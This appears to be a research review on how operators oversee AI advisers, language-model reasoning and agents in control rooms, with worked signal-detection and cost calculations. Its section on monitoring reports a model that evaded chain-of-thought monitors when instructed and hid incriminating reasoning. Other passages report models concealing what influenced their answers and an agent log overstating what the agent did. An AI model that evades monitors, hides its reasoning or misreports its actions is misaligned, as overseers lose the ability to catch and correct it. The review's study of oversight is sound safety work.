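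Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found signs of both effects in *Who Goes First?* (2022). They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI help. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not slow them down, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This is worrying for control rooms, where a disagreement should lead to a check.

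In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe a similar pattern in an earlier study of designs that forced people to think, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its correct advice. They also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a control room that chose its workflow based on operators' preferences might choose badly.

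In both studies, the workflow seems to have changed how readily people agreed (c) more than how well they could tell right advice from wrong (d′). That change may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong diagnosis is much more harmful than rejecting a right one. Judging first had a clearer benefit in the apartment-price experiments, where seeing the model's formula did no detectable harm once people had made their own estimates.

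Showing evidence without a recommendation, as evaluative AI does, has also had mixed results. The display could add a comparison by revealing the system's conclusion after the operator has given hers. She may not have time for this during a coolant leak, but she could choose a diagnosis from a short list with a single tap while the system was still collecting readings. The display could still show urgent alarms before she answered.

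### Landing a probe on Mars

A series of experiments at Georgia Tech came close to a full comparison, because participants judged each case before they saw the AI's recommendation. In the first experiment, reported in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked 90 online participants to act as commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to land a probe. An "AI Mission Computer", whose answers the researchers had scripted, assessed the same landing.

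Some participants began with the background data that the computer was supposedly using: the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe and then saw the computer's judgement. The others skipped this stage. Everyone then studied six charts showing features of the planned descent, such as speed and heating, and decided whether to go ahead. They then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision. Each person completed ten missions, with no time limit.

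Before participants saw the computer's recommendation, the answers of those without the background data typically matched it in 60% to 85% of missions, compared with 80% to 95% for those who had the data (p = 0.0001). Afterwards, both groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so those without the data had changed their answers more often. The computer was always right in this experiment, so every change towards its answer was a correction, although Srivastava and colleagues call the more frequent changes over-reliance.

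A second experiment was a better test. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) recruited another 90 people and set the computer to give the right recommendation in only 60% of missions. Its recommendations were wrong in specific weather conditions, which the participants had to discover for themselves.

| Outcome | Effect of seeing the background data |
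|---|---|
| Shared situation awareness (agreement before seeing the recommendation) | 55–70%, compared with 60–75% without the data; not significant (p = 0.21) |
| Overreliance (final agreement when the computer was wrong) | Lower, falling towards 40% (p = 0.0006) |
| Trust in the computer's capabilities | No significant effect (p = 0.48) |
| Workload | More effort and mental demand |

The reduction in overreliance is the most useful result, though people with the data still accepted about four in ten wrong recommendations. According to the abstracts of the paper and of what appears to be its journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the data also accurately calibrated people's trust. The trust ratings do not support this, because they did not differ significantly between the groups.

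Agreement is also a poor measure of situation awareness. Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement as ideal because the computer was right 60% of the time. But someone who accepted 60% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones would also agree 60% of the time, despite being unable to tell right from wrong recommendations (a d′ of zero).

The design makes it hard to tell why overreliance fell. The computer failed in certain weather, and only the people with background data could see the weather. They also saw the computer's assessment of the conditions, which was always right, even on missions where its recommendation was wrong. If it rated conditions as dangerous, they could reject a recommendation to land without interpreting any of the data. Even so, the result is a good reason to show operators the conditions in which a system is known to fail.

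### Background data or an explanation

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the background data with a one-sentence explanation that appeared with the recommendation and cited two or three of the charts. The computer was again right 60% of the time. The analysis covered 180 people in four groups, though the data for two groups came from the earlier experiments.

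People with neither aid made the right final decision in about 70% of missions. Those with the background data, the explanation or both were right in about 80%, with no significant difference between the three. The explanation may have done as well as the data because, when the recommendation was wrong, the sentence the researchers had written cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation. Anyone who looked at those charts had a good chance of spotting the error. A real system might not direct people to the evidence against its own advice.

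People who saw only the explanation were slightly more likely to change their answer to match the computer's. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that explanations increase reliance, while background data supports people's own judgement. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they report a p-value below 0.0001 for the differences among the four groups, but their F statistic of 3.47 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The test also doesn't compare the explanation directly with the background data.

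### When reasons persuade people without helping them check

The concern that explanations increase reliance goes well beyond these experiments. An explanation can raise trust even when it contains nothing useful. Fok and Weld add that people may look for signs that the explanation is right and explain away anything that seems odd.

Research with uncrewed vehicles partly supports this concern, although students in the 2024 experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* did not accept more wrong advice when transparency was higher. In the wider research, summarised in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), transparency typically makes people's use of advice more accurate, but some studies found no benefit, or found less accurate use because people leaned towards agreeing with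 the advice.

In Pharmer and colleagues' ship-navigation experiment, students did not accept advice blindly. They followed a significantly smaller share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones, but their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was only about 0.5 (0 means no ability to do so).

Persuasion can also raise accuracy if the system is usually right. Fok and Weld point out that in many of the studies where explanations improved performance, the AI was much better than the people it advised. Those people may have improved only because they deferred to the AI more.

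### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people check whether the AI's answer is right. Their main example is an AI that reports whether there is a path through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path.

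To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and note whether people and AI together did better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well when shown just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld presumably knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. It would be more convincing if people who had not seen the results had made those judgements.

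Some explanations allow only a partial check. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another one. When the AI picks the closest of three exits, drawing the path to its choice does not show whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. A diagnosis has a similar problem, because evidence for a leak may fit a failed pump seal equally well.

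By this standard, a bar showing that pressure influenced the diagnosis doesn't help much, because the pressure could be falling for another reason. A camera image of water on the floor would be far better evidence of a leak. Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. This seems right for the camera image, which shows the water whether or not the system used it. But most control-room evidence is less conclusive, so faithfulness still matters.

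An operator who can always tell when the AI is wrong still has to find the right answer. After correctly rejecting a leak diagnosis, for example, they have to work out what the problem is. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right. On their own, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time. When they use the AI's answer if it is right and their own judgement otherwise, their accuracy rises to 82% and 55%.

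Fok and Weld also object to calling every acceptance of wrong advice inappropriate. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, she is sensible to accept its advice even when it turns out to be wrong. This is a fair point about judging a single decision, but measuring overreliance across many decisions is still useful for comparing displays, because it shows which display leads people to accept more wrong advice.

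### When checking is cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easier. Across five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not detectably in small and medium-sized ones. Large mazes take a long time to solve unaided, so the highlighted path saved people much more work. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because following it was almost as tedious as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

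In the version that was easiest to check, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. Each saw about three wrong answers, or about 45 in all, so the true rate of overreliance could still be as high as about 6%. The sample is small, but it suggests that people do not accept wrong advice when the error is obvious.

This is good evidence against the idea that people inevitably over-rely on AI. However, the explanations in these studies always exposed the AI's errors, and a mistaken diagnosis may not break any obvious rule. Some diagnoses can be checked against physical laws. For example, the coolant flowing into a tank minus the coolant flowing out must equal the change in the tank's contents. If a diagnosis implies a leak of two litres a second but the measured flows leave only half a litre a second unaccounted for,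 the display could highlight the difference, like the blue line. This would catch only errors that violate the balance, and only if the flow meters are right.

### Why operators of reliable systems stop checking

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it costs, how often the advice is wrong, how likely the check is to catch an error, and how much harm an error does. If p is the share of advice that is wrong, d is the chance of catching an error, L is the harm from an error and C is the cost of a check, checking pays when

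p × d × L > C

Suppose a check costs 3 units and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs 100 units. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a check saves 4 units on average, so it is worthwhile. If only 2% is wrong, it saves 1.6 units and is not. Checking breaks even when 3/(0.8 × 100), or 3.75%, of the advice is wrong.

This helps explain why operators of reliable systems stop checking. Gegoff and colleagues note that low reliability can lead people to reject good advice, while high reliability can lead them to accept bad advice. The operators' decision may be reasonable, but it can let more errors through. If 5% of the advice is wrong and the operator checks all of it, errors get through in 1% of cases. If the system improves until only 2% is wrong and she stops checking, errors get through in 2% of cases. The total cost falls from 4 to 2 per piece of advice because she no longer spends time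 on checks, but twice as many errors reach the plant.

The sum also shows that, for a reliable system, making checks quicker can matter more than making them more thorough. At an error rate of 2%, even a check that caught every error would save only 2, less than the 3 it takes. Reducing that 3 to 1 would make the check worthwhile at any error rate above 1.25%.

Checking only the riskiest advice can also work. Suppose 2% of all advice is wrong, but the display can identify a tenth of the advice that has an error rate of 11%, while the rest has an error rate of 1%. Checking only that tenth costs an average of 0.3 per piece of advice and saves 0.88. But the errors in the other nine-tenths still get through, and the display gives operators no reason to suspect them.

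An operator may also misjudge the system's error rate. After 50 correct pieces of advice in a row, she might conclude that the system is reliable enough to leave unchecked. But such a run has an 8% chance if the true error rate is 5%, and a 36% chance if it is 2%, so it does not settle which rate is true. She may also weigh the harm of an error differently from the organisation. If she rates it at 30 instead of 100, she will check only if more than 12.5% of the advice is wrong.

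### Telling people to check more carefully

Another approach is to tell people when they are trusting a system too much or too little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants accepted or rejected automated advice about managing uncrewed vehicles. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. All participants worked with both low and high transparency.

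High transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate, sped up their decisions and reduced their workload. The messages did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency.

One possible reason is that the message asked people to do more checking but did not make any check quicker or show which recommendation was wrong. If they already thought checking was not worth the effort, being told to be careful gave them little reason to change their minds. A message such as "The tank level does not match this diagnosis" would be more useful because the operator would know what to check, though the system would first have to detect the mismatch.

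### How well people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives some idea of how often combining human and AI judgement works. It analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as operators often do when they diagnose a fault, the difference from the better of the two alone was −0.27. Neither explanations nor confidence information made a significant difference on average, though some kinds of explanation may help and others may do harm.

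The combination worked best when the person was better than the AI. It then beat both of them working alone (g = 0.46), whereas it fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows the contrast, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
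| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. An operator's own assessment likewise exposes more of the system's errors if she is usually right, because she is then more likely to disagree with the system when it is wrong. Operators' assessments may therefore become less useful as systems improve and operators get less practice.

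In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers updated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

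Unlike the earlier review, the update found that people improved more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this result compares people who had AI help with people who had none. Explanations could increase the improvement by helping people catch errors or by persuading them to defer to an AI that performs better than they do, and the comparison can't show which.

Neither review settles whether a control room should keep an operator in charge, because both measure average performance. An operator who makes routine decisions slightly worse might still be worth having if she prevents one serious accident. The update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests dividing the work, though the finding is only a correlation. For the coolant leak, the software could watch the readings while the operator investigated what the sensors do not cover,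 such as whether a technician has left a valve open. However, an operator who stopped looking at the readings could no longer notice when the software had misread them.

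## Following the reasoning of language models and AI agents as they work

A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it gives an answer, so an operator can follow a diagnosis as it forms and compare it with her own while there is still time to object. When the model runs as an agent that plans, searches documents and operates other software, a display can also show a record of each step. This material is easier to read than a chart of sensor weights, but there is far more of it, and it may not give the real reasons for the conclusion.

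| What the display shows | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The text the model writes on its way to an answer, shown as it appears | It may omit something that influenced the answer |
| Summary of the chain of thought | Another model shortens the text | It may drop the step that contains the error |
| Plans and tool calls | The agent's list of intended steps, and the commands it sends to other software | The plan may change, and a command may not show what it will do |
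| Cited sources | Passages the software retrieved from a collection of documents | A passage may be out of date or may not support the claim |
| Internal readings | Numbers from inside the model, which a small classifier converts into a gauge | The classifier may be responding to something else |

Suppose a language model is diagnosing the coolant leak and writes: "The tank level is falling, and there is no water inside containment. Flow past the pump seal is normal, so the seal is intact. The leak is outside containment." If the operator knows that technicians disconnected the seal's flow meter this morning, she can see that the model relied on a disconnected meter to rule out the seal. She could not have caught this mistake from a display that showed only "leak outside containment, 85%".

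### Why models write their reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be informative. The paper has about 40 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers in which results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. To use a high layer's result in a lower layer, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back in. If a problem takes enough consecutive steps, the model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning.

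Models also tend to write out reasoning they don't need, but training could remove this tendency. The argument is therefore strongest for hard problems. If the model recognises a common fault at once, the chain of thought may have had no effect on the diagnosis.

Even on a hard problem, a model's chain of thought may contain only part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it can still be useful, because a monitor can catch misbehaviour without a complete record of the reasoning. They mainly have in mind an automated monitor that reads every chain of thought and flags suspicious ones. A human operator has less time to read and is more often looking for ordinary mistakes, such as a misread gauge.

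*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using another language model to score a model's chain of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). High legibility with low coverage is dangerous for an operator, because she has little reason to check an explanation that reads smoothly but leaves out a step.

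### Testing whether the chain of thought is faithful

Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

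*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

Models acknowledged some types of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint said that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The last two types are the most relevant to a control room. An operator who types "I think it's the pump seal" may influence the diagnosis without seeing any sign of it in the reasoning. A diagnosis that the model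 gave ten minutes earlier may also influence the new one without the reasoning showing it.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one. He attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. He also scored the same responses in two ways. The acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion was 53.9% when another model judged whether the answer had depended on the hint, and 97.3% when a keyword search came first and counted any mention.

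Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. With the hint about an earlier answer, the model switched its answer in only 650 of about 6,000 attempts, and any change to a question can change the answer of a model that was already unsure. If a hint had no influence, a chain of thought that omits it is not unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that searching for a mention can mislead because a model may mention a hint that did not influence it. The tests are therefore good evidence that omissions happen, but not a reliable estimate of how often they would happen in a control room.

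Young also found, in a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an operator who sees only the explanation attached to the answer will miss much of what the chain of thought contains. Designers could test a summary in the same way, by planting a known influence and checking whether the summary mentions it.

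### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The more detailed system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

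OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

A model that misdiagnoses a leak usually hasn't been told to hide anything, so the results provide little direct evidence of how well an operator could catch the mistake. But they show that a display designed around one model's chain of thought may work less well with its successor, so whoever runs the control room would have to repeat the faithfulness tests before each upgrade.

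Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability might be fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, and rewarding reasoning that looks good may make the text a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. New architectures could also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

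Korbak and colleagues point out that showing users the chain of thought could let them notice and report problems, but could also put developers under pressure to train the text to look safe. They don't recommend for or against it. If control room operators rated each explanation and the developer trained the model on those ratings, the chain of thought might similarly become more convincing without becoming more accurate. As a precaution, the developer could leave the chain of thought out of training and use the ratings only to improve a separate summary.

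### Whether readers notice errors in the reasoning

In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they sometimes or often reviewed models' reasoning. People who read the reasoning may still miss mistakes in it.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one chain of thought about whether the behaviour in a picture and short description was morally acceptable. Some chains were intact, and others had been edited to remove an important step, add a contradiction or insert an invented detail. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The table adds d′, calculated from the group percentages with the error as the signal.

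| Chain of thought | Readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Readers were much worse at spotting a missing step than an error in the written text. This is a serious weakness because missing steps were also the most common error in models' unedited chains of thought. An operator is likely to do worse than these readers, since nobody asks her after each diagnosis whether it contains an error. But she knows her plant, and may notice a missing tank level more easily than a stranger would notice a missing moral consideration.

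A confident tone ("clearly", "without doubt") reduced the odds that readers would report an error by about 40%, but did not change how much they trusted the system or agreed with it. The estimate covers reasoning chains with and without errors, so the tone may have made people less willing to report errors in general rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

A more organised layout does not necessarily help people find errors in a model's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to find errors planted in reasoning chains, which were shown in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct chains. With a format that gave a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%, yet slightly more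 people preferred this format. With a format that broke the problem into sub-problems, they located 90.5% of the errors but raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

Each person looked for errors in only one problem, so each format received at most 50 judgements. A few people could therefore account for the differences in false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats and could compare them, which an operator normally can't do.

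Interactive formats have helped people check a model's reasoning better than plain text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people correctly judged 73.5% of answers with an ordinary chain of thought and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the steps, and they worked faster with the graph. This is compatible with the results of Lim and colleagues, because the formats they tested came from methods for improving a model's answers, whereas the interactive ones were designed to help people check them. For the coolant leak, a useful design would let the operator select "flow past the pump seal is normal" and see the meter, its current value and when it last reported.

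### Turning internal activations into a gauge

If the text leaves something out, the information may still be inside the model. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether some property is present, for example whether the model is treating a pressure sensor as faulty. The simplest kind multiplies each activation hᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and an offset b, and converts the total into a probability:

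p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

To find the weights, engineers record the model's activations on examples where they know whether the property is present, then train the classifier on those activations. For example, with two activations of 1.5 and −0.5, weights of 2 and 1, and an offset of −1, the total is 1.5 and the gauge would show 82%. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the calculation is quick enough to repeat for every token. A display could average the last few values to keep the needle steady.

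An early example is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, published in 2024 by Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues. They trained probes on a version of the chatbot Llama 2 to estimate what the model had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the conversation showed the estimates and updated them as the user typed. Users could also set an attribute, which changed the model's activations and therefore its replies.

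The nineteen people who tried the dashboard appreciated seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and it helped them notice biased replies and feel more in control. They knew their own age and education, so they could tell at once when the dashboard was wrong, which operators usually can't do. The study also did not measure whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers.

Before a gauge like this could serve as a control-room instrument, engineers would need to train and test the probe on simulated faults, because a probe that works on invented conversations may fail on plant data. They would also have to show that the property the probe measures affects the diagnosis, because a probe can find information that the model stores but never uses. They would test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. They would have to repeat this work after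 every update to the model.

When a problem is rare, most of the probe's alarms can be false. Suppose the probe detects 90% of the cases in which the model ignores a sensor, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. If the model ignores the sensor in one diagnosis out of 100, only about 15% of the alarms will be genuine, and operators may stop checking them.

A probe also detects only the property it was trained to detect. Another approach applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, which gives the words the model is closest to writing at that point. This could reveal a diagnosis that nobody thought to train a probe for. But the result is only a list of likely words, and an operator could easily mistake "seal" near the top for the model's conclusion.

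A gauge may be most useful when it contradicts the chain of thought. If the chain of thought cites the pressure reading while the gauge indicates that the model is treating that sensor as faulty, the operator has a specific reason to check the sensor. Finding out whether this helps operators reject wrong diagnoses would require an experiment with them, even if the probe were highly accurate.

### Agents that take more steps than a person can read

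An agent can take hundreds of steps while the operator is busy with something else. Designers usually let the operator review the plan before the agent starts, watch or reread a log of its actions, and approve the most important actions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied these features in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent uses a web browser and other software. Twelve employees of a technology company used it for three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and inspect screenshots. Even so, excluding attempts affected by technical problems or lack of time, 16 of 31 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, comparing the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets for a family, went wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

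In one case, an agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. An agent's log contains only the agent's claims about what happened, so a display should take the result from the equipment itself. For example, it should show "valve closed" based on the valve's position sensor, and show the agent's message as "close command sent".

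The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another twelve people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, more with summaries organised around citations, and the most with a list of the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An overview of the process can easily look sensible even when the agent made a mistake in carrying out one step.

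The final version listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it than with the original display (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With so few people, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a display that helps people work faster but makes them more confident when they miss an error could do harm in a control room.

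Reviewers may also need to see what the agent looked for and did not find, and which sources it never opened. For the coolant leak, an operator who read "searched for maintenance records on the pump seal: none found" would know that the agent made its diagnosis without accounting for this morning's work.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

An approval prompt stops the agent before an important action, so the operator doesn't have to read the long log. But the action may look harmless on its own. Closing valve B may be routine, for example, but if the agent closed valve A an hour ago, closing B could cut off the last flow of coolant.

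Approval prompts that show only a command make it harder for users to review what an agent is about to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fell into both groups.) For example, a user asked to approve running a familiar script can't see from the prompt what instructions the script contains.

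Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a permission prompt that states the combined effect of an agent's actions. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The prompt repeats the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and says that the file came from raw invoice rows. It links this statement to the recorded events but does not say whether the action violates the instruction.

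Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The d′ and c values come from the group percentages, with a legitimate request as the signal.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 |
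| Exact action, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 |

More information made people more cautious and better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which more than doubled the decision time and made the work more demanding. Organising the same facts by consequence seemed to help further and saved a few seconds, but the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

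The statements in the experiment were always correct, but the software that would have to detect violations found 89.2% of 120 when Hossain and colleagues tested it. Reviewers would approve about 32% of violations if they approved all those the software missed, because the prompt looked reassuring, and 24.2% of the rest. This is no better than with the plain log, so reviewers should still have easy access to the log. In real use, far fewer than half of agents' requests are unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably approve a larger share of them.

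Writing rules in advance does not remove the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved actions as they came up with people who wrote their own permission rules. In an initial sample of 94 people, which also included a group with an automatic mode, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions during the task did. When prompted about actions that went beyond the agent's task, people without rules approved 40.3% and people with their own rules approved 66.8%. The second comparison is weak because the rule writers saw prompts only for actions their rules had referred back to them.

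### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some users in the file-damage reports had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

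*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that having a reviewer check every action can be less safe than having her check fewer, because she gets tired. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions during a shift and four are harmful. If she reviews only the 20 that the software ranks as riskiest, which include three of the harmful ones, and is alert enough to reject 80% of the harmful actions she sees, she stops 2.4 on average. If she reviews all 200 and her rejection rate for harmful actions falls to 50%, she stops two on average.

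The result depends on the ranking. If the 20 riskiest actions included only two of the harmful ones, she would stop 1.6 on average, and asking her about every action would be better. The result also depends on how fast she tires. Designers would have to measure that with real operators over a whole shift, because an experiment with 12 decisions is much too short to show it.

Reversibility is a sensible basis for deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are difficult to undo, instead of treating every action of the same type as equally risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes software that lets an agent ask when its confidence is low. This reduces prompts but misses mistakes the agent is confident about, so an irreversible action should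 trigger a prompt regardless of confidence.

The responses a prompt offers matter too. The same paper describes prompts that offer only "allow" and "deny", and others that let the user edit the action before approving it. An operator who agrees that the line needs isolating but knows that the agent has picked the wrong valve can correct the valve number if the prompt allows edits. Otherwise, she can only refuse and hope for a better proposal. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. After each refusal, the screen should therefore show what the agent has recorded as forbidden.

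### A proposed assistant for a detector control room

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these ideas in a design for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. FIT is the part of the ALICE experiment that times particle collisions and triggers data recording, so ALICE can't collect physics data without it. Operators watch it around the clock. When some channels start giving poor data, they have to use several separate tools to work out whether the cause is a brief communication fault, a wrong setting or broken hardware.

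The assistant would use a language model that alternates between reasoning and checking live readings, alarm histories and approved documents. Each answer would include the passages it used, with each document's identifier, version and date. Experts would set how long each document is valid and retire or mark outdated procedures. This would help keep citations from misleading operators with outdated procedures, but an operator would still have to check that a current procedure fits the fault in front of her.

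A separate classifier would grade each incident as information, warning or critical, and the language model could not change the grade. Experts would have their own panel for reviewing the data and logic behind a recommendation. The operator who has to act on the recommendation would apparently see less of the reasoning.

At first the assistant could only read data. Later it could propose commands from a pre-approved list, such as resetting certain circuit boards. The operator would see the reason for the command and a preview of the low-level operations, and would have to confirm the command before it could run. Conventional software would then check the state of the equipment and block the command if it was unsafe. This check is valuable because it does not depend on the language model or on the operator's attention.

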